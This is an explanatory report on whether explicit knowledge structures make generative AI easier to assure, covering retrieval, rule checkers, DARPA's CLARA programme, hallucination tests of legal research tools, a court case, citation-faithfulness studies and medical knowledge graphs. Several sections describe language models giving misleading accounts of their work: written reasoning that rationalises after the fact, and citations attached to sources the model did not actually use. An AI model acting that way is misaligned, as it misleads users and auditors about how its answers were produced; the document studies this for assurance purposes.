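# Explicit knowledge in generative AI: whether it makes safety assurance easier, and what new risks it brings

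## What knowledge structure is, and what assurance asks of it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code on request. The best-known kind is the language model, a neural network trained to produce text. Language models write fluently about almost any subject, but they sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, an error called hallucination. Many developers therefore connect the model to a knowledge structure, an explicit store of facts or rules, outside the model's weights, that a person can read and edit. The store may be as simple as a folder of source documents or as strict as a set of logical axioms. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic or graphs.

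Developers hope that such a system is easier to audit than a language model alone, giving those responsible for it better grounds for saying whether it is safe to use. How much easier it is depends a good deal on what the structure does inside the system and which errors it does not address.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by tiny amounts until the model predicts its training text well.

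If a customer asks such a model whether a shop will refund a purchase, the answer comes out of the same arithmetic. What the model has learned about refunds is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, so there is no single entry for the shop's deadline that an auditor could look up or the shop could delete. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers train these models on a simple objective and find out afterwards what they can do, rather than building them line by line to a full specification. Interpretability researchers have traced some individual mechanisms inside large networks, so Lee and colleagues go a little too far when they also say that such mechanisms are not interpretable in causal terms. But these fragments are far from a rulebook that someone could read through and sign.

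Mathematical proof does not fill the gap either. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to formally verify a neural network grows exponentially with the network's depth and width. Existing tools can verify small controllers, but none can verify a model with billions of weights without drastic simplification.

### Three places for a knowledge structure

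Source documents are the loosest kind of knowledge structure. A knowledge graph is stricter. It stores facts as links between named things, such as "drug A inhibits enzyme B", usually under a scheme of permitted types that lets a program reject links that make no sense. A symbolic rule is an explicit if-then statement that a program applies exactly as written. Specifications and proofs are the strictest kinds. A specification states formally what a system must do, and a small trusted program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Documents can cover anything that people write about, but they leave the interpretation to the reader. Formal representations remove that ambiguity, but people often have to write them by hand, as Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) note in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*.

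The same structure can do quite different work depending on where it sits. Suppose a shop refunds any item within 30 days of delivery, except that it refunds clearance items only if they are faulty. As a rule:

refund due if (days since delivery ≤ 30) and (not clearance, or faulty)

A customer writes that she ordered a clearance kettle five weeks ago, that it arrived three weeks ago, and that the lid will not shut. She is entitled to a refund under the rule because the kettle is faulty and 21 days have passed since delivery.

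In the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, the model reads the structure. A program searches the shop's documents, adds the refund paragraph to the prompt ahead of the customer's question, and has the model answer from it. The reply links to the paragraph, so an auditor can compare the two. But nothing guarantees that the reply follows from the paragraph. The model could wrongly count 35 days from the order date and refuse the refund, while still linking to the right paragraph.

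A developer can instead use the structure to check what the model has written. After the model drafts its refusal, a translation step turns the message and the draft into logical statements (delivered 21 days ago, clearance, faulty, refund refused). A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can all be true together, then tests them against the rule. Here the statements contradict the rule, so the system blocks the draft or sends it back. Amazon sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a formal policy in this way. Some checks run while the model is still writing. Guo and colleagues describe systems that rule out any next token that would break a grammar or leave the recorded paths of a knowledge graph.

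The structure can also produce the answer. The model fills in a short form with the delivery date, whether the item was on clearance, and whether it was faulty. A program applies the refund rule to the form, and the model puts the result into a polite sentence. The rule determines the result, and the log shows which conditions were met. The weak point is the form, because the model can fill it in wrongly. If it enters the order date as the delivery date, the program can apply the rule correctly and still refuse a refund that the customer is due.

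### Assurance and the assurance case

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can examine, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers set that confidence out in an assurance case (or safety case), a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. A small one for the shop, with the rule program making the decisions, might read:

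- Claim: the refund assistant grants and refuses refunds as the shop's policy requires, for orders placed on its website.
- Argument: the rule program makes every decision, so the claim holds if the rule matches the policy, the model fills in the form correctly, and the reply matches the program's result.
- Evidence: the policy manager's signed review of the rule; a clerk's comparison of the model's form entries with her own on 500 past messages; an automatic match of every reply against the program's result.

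The parts of this case differ in strength. The manager can review the whole rule because it is one line long, but the clerk can check only a sample of messages. Even if she finds no error in 500 messages, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and that bound applies only to messages like those she sampled.

Lee and colleagues explain that older assurance cases relied on predictability. The same input gave the same output, engineers understood the components, and once a system had met fixed requirements, the assurance argument remained valid until the design changed. With generative AI, however, evaluators often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they instead try to show that the system is no worse than what it replaces. The company that owns the application also often does not control the model, which a supplier may update without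 notice.

In the refund case, an update by the supplier makes the clerk's 500 comparisons out of date, but the manager's review of the rule still stands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for vehicles and drones, makes the general point that engineers need not verify the whole system again if they can show that a replacement component meets the same stated contract. This may be the most practical argument for structure for a buyer of AI services, because the benefit does not depend on the model itself becoming more transparent.

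### Explanation, grounding and verification

Vendors and researchers often conflate these three. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular answer. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and many explanations are not. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning a language model writes out can be an after-the-fact rationalisation. They also point out that popular tools for explaining neural networks fit a simpler model around a single decision, and that this model may not match the network's real behaviour.

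Grounding means tying a statement to an identified source or fact that supports it. Moghaddam (2026) warns in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* that grounding alone does not guarantee that a statement is correct or complete. Verification means using a fixed procedure to check whether an output meets a specification.

Any of these can occur without the others. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, provides verification with very little explanation. A proof checker confirms each finished proof, but Chiatti and colleagues note that the system cannot explain why it proposed a particular intermediate step. *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (Ly, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that provides explanation without verification. The classifier identifies an aircraft by its attributes. It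 scored slightly lower than an ordinary network on two sets of aerial images, with 89.7 per cent against 92.1 on one and 91.1 against 92.5 on the other. In return, an analyst could trace a wrong identification to the attribute that the system had misjudged. This helps analysts find faults, but it does not certify that any given identification is right.

Moghaddam's own proposal shows how easily a check on grounding can be mistaken for a stronger check. In it, a language model drafts an argument, and a fixed program decides whether the draft may enter the official record. Every claim must cite at least one piece of evidence or be labelled "assumption". The evidence must come from an approved class of sources, the required procedural steps must be present, no claims may directly conflict, and the record must show which model, prompt and human edits produced each part. These conditions are sensible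 and a program can enforce them without exception, but none of them tests whether the evidence supports the claim. A refusal that links to the correct refund paragraph but is based on a misreading of it would still meet the evidence requirement. The proposal is supported by worked examples and not by a measured trial, so how often this would happen is unknown.

### Four questions

The argument for structure runs roughly as follows. People can read the stored knowledge, so they can correct it. The system answers from that knowledge, so its answers are as good as the knowledge. And if an answer is wrong, someone will be able to see why. Each step rests on a premise that can fail, which gives four questions to ask of any such system:

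1. Is the stored knowledge right, and complete for the case?
2. Did the system translate ordinary language into it correctly?
3. Did the stored knowledge determine the answer, or merely accompany it?
4. Does someone able to spot an error look?

Readable knowledge can still be wrong. The shop's rule may omit a consumer law that overrides its 30-day limit, and a program will then consistently refuse lawful refunds. Moghaddam concedes that turning a policy into checkable constraints may lose nuances of context, and that a system can enforce a biased rule as faithfully as a fair one. Knowledge also goes out of date. Guo and colleagues warn of graphs that no longer match current regulations, so that the system gives outdated explanations that cite a source but are, in effect, hallucinations.

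Translation usually has two steps. Someone turns the policy into a rule once, and experts have time to review it. The system must then turn each new message into facts, thousands of times a day, and nobody reviews most of them. For example, it must decide whether a lid that will not shut counts as a fault, which the rule doesn't specify. Zheng and colleagues give a more serious example from driving. If the perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its map of the scene, the reasoning that follows may be formally correct but start from false facts.

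Whether the knowledge determined the answer depends mostly on where the knowledge sits in the system. A model that reads a document can ignore or contradict it. A checker can reject an answer but does not write it, and the reasons the model gives for an approved answer may be unrelated to the checker's rule. The design ensures that the knowledge determined the answer only when the knowledge structure itself produces the answer and the final wording preserves that result.

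People can catch errors in a readable trace only if they read it and have the knowledge, time and willingness to disagree. Moghaddam's design includes a screen for human override because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation.

An example with invented numbers shows how the four combine. Suppose the stored knowledge, the translation and the link to the answer each hold in 95 per cent of cases, independently of one another. All three then hold in about 86 per cent of cases, and at least one fails in roughly one case in seven. A reviewer who checks every case and catches half of the failures reduces that to one in fourteen. If nobody checks the cases, the rate stays at one in seven, however clear the trace is.

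### The hopeful view: DARPA's CLARA programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, makes the most ambitious case for structure. In *CLARA* (2026), the page announcing its Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning programme, DARPA complains that the dominant approach in industry is to "tack" reasoning components onto a language model, and that the resulting systems typically have weak assurance. In published answers to applicants, DARPA (2026) explained that tacked-on reasoning often looks like a model sending requests to an external reasoning system. By that standard, all three refund assistants have tacked-on structure.

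CLARA's researchers are to put logic "in the guts" of the learning system, so that both its training and its answers are based on automated reasoning. Chiatti and colleagues describe techniques that illustrate what this could mean. Some developers penalise a network during training whenever it breaks a rule, which makes violations rarer but still possible. Others add a final layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero, or design the network so that it cannot break the rule at all.

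The programme defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks of logic. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), a briefing by the programme's manager, sets targets for meeting this definition. The system must prove its outputs automatically and have an error rate no higher than the best existing system's. Its explanations must be hierarchical, unfold in at most ten parts, and be clear to a subject expert with no training in logic. Computing time may grow only polynomially with the amount of knowledge.

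That last target is hard to meet, as Grosof's own example shows. Fully describing how 600 uncertain statements depend on one another takes 2^600 numbers, which is more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent clusters of ten, it takes only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. This reduction depends on finding the clusters. When an applicant asked what happens if nobody knows the structure in advance, DARPA replied that learning it is one of the programme's technical challenges.

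Grosof also cites a 2015 pilot as a precedent. It encoded a Federal Reserve regulation on banks as rules, so that a compliance officer could ask about a transaction and read the proof behind the answer. Grosof, who co-wrote the pilot, gives order-of-magnitude estimates of its gains over what was then essentially manual work: about a thousand times the speed, a millionth of the marginal cost and a hundredth of the false alarms. The pilot is still a fair example of the hopeful view, in a domain where the rules already existed as text.

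CLARA's definition covers some of the four questions better than others. Vetted building blocks address whether the knowledge is right, and proofs address whether it determined the answer. The definition gives less attention to translation. When an applicant asked who would connect the outputs of neural networks to logical symbols, DARPA replied that the research teams' techniques "could" address it. Another applicant pointed out that guarantees about probabilities hold only if the network's probabilities are accurate, and asked how likely a threat must be before a target area may include a school bus. DARPA answered that systems should report probabilities with information about their reliability, such as upper and lower bounds, but did not give a threshold.

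An applicant asked whether logical proofs would be enough to demonstrate explainability, or whether teams should plan for the ethics approval that studies with people require. DARPA does not expect the teams building the systems to need that approval. But the limit of ten parts does not by itself make a proof easy to read. If the limit applies at each level of the hierarchy, an explanation three levels deep may contain a thousand statements.

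These are all goals. An amendment from DARPA (2026) set 22 June 2026 as the planned start, and each team can receive up to $2 million for a feasibility study and a proof of concept. *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the agency sees only "preliminary hope" in existing systems of this type.

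### What remains unsolved

Zheng and colleagues would put the added structure outside the model and keep the model itself out of the trusted part of the system. The model proposes a program, a plan or a proof, and an independent checker accepts or rejects it. A rejection comes with a counterexample that guides the next attempt. In a vehicle, a simple verified controller takes over when the learned controller nears the limits of what the evidence supports. They regard full verification of general-purpose models as a worthwhile long-term challenge, but see no reason to delay deployment until it is achieved.

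Theirs is the more practical position for systems in use today, since most organisations that deploy a language model cannot rebuild it. But DARPA's complaint still applies where the components connect. Chiatti and colleagues find that when a language model calls outside tools, reliability also depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, and that both steps are often brittle. They call assurance the hardest of their four design dimensions for industrial systems, and have so far described it only qualitatively.

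A checker also needs a specification to check against, which Zheng and colleagues call the specification bottleneck. Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations, and a phrase like "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning without context. Language models can help draft specifications, and Guo and colleagues look forward to models that compile whole statutes into logic. But a well-formed formula can still omit an exception in the source, so the question of whether the translation is faithful arises again for the specification itself.

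Guo and colleagues also identify a gap in measurement. Benchmarks mostly score whether the answer was right, and a system can reach right answers by shortcuts that do not appear in its displayed reasoning. Few published systems produce formal reasoning traces, and the field has no standard measure of whether a trace matches the computation behind it. Until one exists, an auditor has to rely largely on trust to answer the third question, unless the system's design settles it.

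An assurance case also has to combine different kinds of evidence. The shop's case rests on a manager's signature, a statistical sample and an automatic match of replies to results, and real cases also include proofs, simulations and field reports. Zheng and colleagues argue against reducing these to a single confidence score, because each is valid only under its own assumptions, and a change in the model or its surroundings may invalidate one without affecting the rest. They call for a theory of how the evidence combines to support a claim about the whole system, which they list as an open problem.

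## Legal research tools that cite their sources

Retrieved documents with citations are the lightest form of knowledge structure, and lawyers in the United States have been able to buy tools that use them since late 2023. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI that October. Its main rival, Thomson Reuters, added AI-Assisted Research to its Westlaw database in November and launched Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on guides by the company's in-house lawyers, in January 2024. Each tool answers plain-English questions in prose, with links to legal sources. Because the linked documents are genuine and professionally indexed, these tools are a fairly good test of how much good sources alone can improve a language model's answers.

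### From a question to a cited answer

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested all three. One of their questions was when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992 but abandoned it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, so it no longer applies.

To answer such a question, a tool first searches its database. It may match keywords, or it may turn the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for passages with similar numbers. All three tools list the documents they retrieved, so an auditor can inspect the results. But similar wording is a poor guide to legal authority. Three decades of opinions discuss undue burden at length, and a text match doesn't show which of them are still good law.

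The tool then cuts the documents down to the passages that go into the prompt. None of the three tools shows the user which passages the model received. If an answer doesn't reflect a crucial sentence, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model received it.

Next, the model writes its answer with the passages in its input. The auditor can compare each sentence with the listed documents but cannot observe how the model arrived at it. The tool may insert citations as the model writes or add them in a second pass, and the links look the same either way.

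Both companies also run a citator, a service that flags cases later courts have rejected. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered that the undue burden standard still applied and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. The case is real, no court has overturned it, and LexisNexis's citator marked it with a positive symbol. But the answer relied on a passage in *Reynolds* that describes *Casey*, which has been overruled, so the symbol was misleading about the claim.

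A citator can also remove evidence that an answer is wrong. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. They suspect that the tool adds citations in a second pass and omits any case the citator has red-flagged. If so, the overruled rule stays in the answer, but readers lose the citation that would have led them to the overruling.

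### The 2024 tests

The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions in March 2024, before the main test, so that the results could not influence which questions they chose. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The team pasted each question into the tools by hand. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, which they instructed to cite case law but gave no documents to consult.

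Legally trained scorers first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made an answer incorrect, while an answer that was right but partial counted as correct. They then checked whether the citations in each correct answer supported it. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided the point. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

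Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is ungrounded or a refusal. Only answers that are both correct and grounded count as accurate. Another scorer, using only the written criteria, re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original result on 85 per cent of them.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
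| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped. How much it helped depends on how one counts the questions they didn't answer. Ask Practical Law AI had a low overall hallucination rate largely because it answered so few questions. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, the hallucinated share was about 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI, 44 per cent for Westlaw's tool and 46 per cent for Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers found that direct responses from the last two, both Thomson Reuters tools, were not statistically more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

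An earlier study by members of the same group found that general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58 to 82 per cent of legal queries. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* repeats this range alongside the new results. The two studies used different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure the benefit of retrieval.

Longer answers may explain part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports the researchers' suggestion that longer answers contain more statements that can be false. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis. If every word carried the same risk of error, a rate of 17 per cent at 219 words would rise to about 26 per cent at 350, which would account for a little over half of the gap.

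The tools also tended to fail at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 per cent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's, often after the tool had found relevant documents. A hallucination could have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them without seeing the tools' inner workings. Still, the pattern suggests that a better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool.

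These results come from one spring. The researchers chose hard questions because those are the ones lawyers need to research, and they do not present the percentages as error rates for everyday use.

### Real cases cited for things they do not say

Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail involve a real source. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* as a Supreme Court ruling that a lender's receipt of the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as the return of part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a Missouri statute makes unauthorised camping on state land an offence, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck down the statute in that case.

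Westlaw's tool also reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the sentence it relied on describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it supplied a real case by another judge.

A program that checks whether each cited case exists would pass all of these answers. Comparing an answer's wording with the opinion would not reliably catch the error either, because the camping statute does appear in the background part of *Byrd*. Someone has to read on to the decision and know that it is the part that counts. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

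Outright invention had not disappeared. Westlaw's tool attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules a paragraph that they do not contain.

### The vendors' replies, and newer products

The first version of the study, in May 2024, included only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected, fairly, that this tool was never meant for researching cases and statutes. But LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the researchers had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool and been refused, so the company had caused the problem itself. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool did worse than Lexis+ AI.

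LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, that the study defined hallucination broadly, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. It said its promise of hallucination-free citations covered linked citations, which a user can open and review. In a separate statement, LexisNexis (2024) said the two companies' products were hard to compare directly.

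Much of the disagreement comes from how hallucination is defined. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", then explained that made-up case names and statutes had become rare. They can be rare even in a tool that misstates real cases a third of the time. But the fact that a case exists doesn't help a lawyer who relies on a wrong description of it, so the wider definition, which counts such errors, is more useful for assurance.

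Both companies have since released new products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (April 2026), a practitioner's commentary, dates LexisNexis's Protégé to January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel to August 2025, and cautions that the study covers neither. It gives no error rate for either product, but relays a report that Thomson Reuters's internal tests had shown fewer hallucinations than the study, and a blogger's complaint that the vendors had kept such data private. Language models have improved greatly since spring 2024, so the old percentages are no guide to the current tools, and a buyer who wants up-to-date error rates needs a new test.

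### *United States v. Farris*

*United States v. Farris*, an opinion issued on 3 April 2026 by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, documents one failure of a newer product. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing against a sentencing enhancement for playing a leading role. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name of his lawyer's main brief, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

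They then found three quotations that do not appear in the sources the brief cited. The brief attributed one to the commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the other two to the court's earlier decisions in *Washington* and *Anthony*. All three sources are real. The court searched other authorities for similar language and found none, which ruled out a simple mix-up of references.

The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed an enhancement in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The court did set aside an enhancement in *Anthony*, but its reason was how the trial court had counted participants, which was irrelevant to Farris. The brief attributed the ruling to a lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had conceded that he did.

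When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours and repeated the process for the reply brief. He admitted that the false quotations came from the AI and that he had not checked the draft properly.

The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Farris's lawyer. Lawyers must verify the citations and propositions they submit, whatever tools they use. The court cited Magesh and colleagues in adding that this applies even when the tool comes from a trusted legal supplier. It refused him payment for the appeal and removed him from the case. It also sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings, and to the Kentucky Bar Association. The appeal had to start again with new briefs from a new lawyer.

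One brief can't establish how often CoCounsel makes such errors, but it does show that a product released after the study could still produce the kind of error the study describes. A text search of the cited documents would have exposed the false quotations in seconds, whereas only someone who read the decisions could have found the ones that were misdescribed.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

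A citation is correct if its source supports the claim. A correct citation can still be unfaithful, meaning that the model did not use the source to produce the claim.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those the tool retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the tool retrieves one document that gives it as Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. A model could take the answer from the first document and cite it, or it could produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then look for a matching document and cite the same one. The two outputs would be identical. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation. It can cause visible errors, such as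 citing the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

To detect this from outside the model, they had Command R+, a model designed for retrieval, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages and cite the passages it used. They then took a few words that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage, and asked again. If the model cites passages for their content, the added words should not change its citations.

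When researchers planted the words of the original statement in a random, unrelated document, the model cited that document for the statement in 116 of 936 cases (12 per cent). The rate was 57 per cent for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else. These figures cover only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

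*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test in September with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control, which used the same passages without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still there.

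When the words were planted in a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, the citation moved in 14.0 per cent of cases on one set of Wikipedia questions, 9.1 per cent on a second and 14.8 per cent on a third. It moved in only 2.9 per cent of cases on a set based on other web text. The control rate was zero, so the planted words caused the whole effect.

The control mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had picked these passages because they had been cited, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100 per cent. With the planted words, it was 79 to 90 per cent if any citation of the passage counted. When the researchers counted only citations for the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, so their higher figures are less reliable. The two studies also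 used different models and prompts, so the difference between 57 and 14 per cent is not evidence that citations have become more faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other developers had trained to search for information, starting from the same base model and rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the base model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and it did not let the models run their own searches. Even so, the results don't support the idea that rewarding correct answers also makes citations more faithful.

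Khan and Bhuyan's percentages measure how often a few planted words can shift a citation away from its original source. This does not establish their claim that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful, because the model may well have used the Ledger article in its original answer. They also concede that, because the altered passage contains the words of the claim, a model told to answer from the passages could legitimately cite it. They have not checked by hand how often that applies. The safer conclusion is that citations partly follow surface wording, and that a reader cannot tell from a citation when this has happened.

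van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, a study from June, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured how the model's preference for starting a citation changed. A score of 0 meant that the copied signal had no effect, and 1 that it fully restored the behaviour of the other run.

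No single component controlled citation. Disrupting one component removed more than 60 per cent of the effect, but restoring any one typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent. An important early signal marked that the name in the question, "Uganda", had also appeared in the document. The signals at the point where the model produced the answer itself were not among the most decisive.

The researchers could also make the model cite more or less. Strengthening the relevant components by a fifth restored over 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly affected the accuracy of the answers. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there. This suggests that the process that triggers a citation is at least partly separate from the one that produces the answer.

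It does not prove that the answers ignored the documents, because the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answers. The design also makes it hard to tell whether the model responds to the matching name alone, because the relevant document contained both the name and the answer, while the irrelevant one contained neither. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test. The experiment also used one small model reading single-sentence documents, which is very different from a commercial legal tool.

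### Whether faithfulness matters

For a single answer that she has checked, a practising lawyer would be right to say that what went on inside the model doesn't matter. If the cited case supports the claim, she can rely on it in court, because a judge will ask what the case decided, not how she found it.

Developers can also automate some of the checking. In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a second model to test whether the cited passages imply each statement in a draft, and delete the statements that fail. They also have the first model answer from one passage at a time and label each answer with its passage, so that the final answer can reuse those labels. They report better citations on four sets of questions with no loss of accuracy. The test still checks only whether a passage supports a statement, and a model that sees a single passage can draw on its training and happen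 to agree with the passage. Magesh and colleagues rejected automatic scoring for their own study because support in law often depends on something outside the cited document, such as a later case that overrules it.

An assurance case has to use a tool's past answers to predict its future ones, and correct answers with supporting citations may not be enough for that. Suppose one tool takes its answers from the documents it retrieves, while another answers from its training and then finds a document that agrees. An auditor asks each tool 500 questions of settled law, and both answer every one correctly with a supporting citation. The auditor can't tell from these results which tool relies on the documents. If a legislature then shortens a filing deadline from 30 days to 14 and the publisher updates its database, the first tool will start to answer 14, but the second may keep answering 30 while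 linking to the amended statute.

Something like this may have happened with the undue burden standard. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the standard still applied and cited three articles, all of which discuss its reversal. One has "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The model could also have simply misread the articles. But Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may have seen far more text about a general rule than about an exception to it, and may follow its training over the documents in its prompt. The same could happen with an old rule and its replacement.

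An auditor can test for this without seeing inside the model. Wallat and colleagues note that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful system should change its answer or turn to other evidence. A vendor can run that test on a copy of its database. Customers cannot edit the database, but they can ask about law that has recently changed, where an answer from old training data would be wrong. The 70 questions on jurisdictions and recent changes partly served this purpose in 2024, and hallucination rates were slightly higher on them than on the other questions.

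A tool that follows its documents closely can still give a wrong answer, because it will also follow an overruled case or one from the wrong state. The model's training might sometimes have helped it avoid the mistake. But when the documents determine the answers, an editor can remove the bad case or improve the search, and this corrects every later answer that would have relied on that case. Otherwise, the tool may go on giving the old answer even after an editor fixes the database.

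## Medical answers drawn from a knowledge graph

Many errors in legal research tools happen because the model misreads the long passages it is given. A knowledge graph should leave less to misread because it stores knowledge as single statements, which a person can also check one at a time. Medicine suits this format better than law does, since many useful medical facts are short (this drug treats that disease) and experts have already catalogued many of them.

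### Building and searching a graph

A graph stores each link as a triple, such as (clarithromycin, inhibits, CYP3A4), and triples that share a name join up into a network.

Experts curate some graphs by hand. The best-known medical example is SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary used in more than 80 countries. Its international edition contains over 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026, *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*). Many of these relationships are "is a" links, which place a narrow concept under a broader one. But curation is expensive, and *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* notes that curated graphs may lag behind clinical knowledge.

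Many developers therefore have a language model extract the links. A program cuts the documents into chunks, the model lists the triples it finds in each chunk, and the program merges the lists, treating different mentions of the same drug or disease as one point. Some systems then have a model summarize each cluster of closely linked points.

The system must first match the terms in a question to points in the graph. A patient may write "my cholesterol tablet" where the graph has "simvastatin". *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, a study of rare genetic diseases, uses two methods to do this. In the first, the language model writes a formal query, much like a database search. In the second, a program looks for the points most similar to the terms in the question. The second method works better with models that write poor queries.

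Matching the names in a query to those stored in the graph matters a great deal. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, report that none of their model's queries returned a result when it made up names for the items it was looking up. After they added a search for the stored names and some worked examples, 82 per cent returned a result.

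### One answer, link by link

Suppose a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks whether she can start clarithromycin, an antibiotic. The system finds both drugs in the graph and looks for a path between them. Two links meet at the same enzyme:

- clarithromycin → inhibits → CYP3A4
- simvastatin → broken down by → CYP3A4

Getting an answer from the path still requires a rule that if one drug inhibits an enzyme, the level of any drug that the enzyme breaks down may rise. By this rule, simvastatin may build up in the patient's blood, where too much of it can damage muscle. An auditor can read the rule if a program applies it, but if the language model supplies it from its training, the auditor sees only two links and a conclusion, and has to trust the step between them.

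The auditor can open the source of each link and check that the link names the right drug, states the right relation and is still current. If the extraction step had recorded "induces" (speeds up) instead of "inhibits", the same rule-based reasoning would predict that simvastatin levels fall instead of rise.

A missing link is harder to spot because the trace contains no false statement for the auditor to find. Without the second link there is no path, and a system that treats "no path" as "no interaction" will tell the patient that the combination is safe. An outdated link does appear in the trace, but it looks the same as a current one unless the graph also stores a date.

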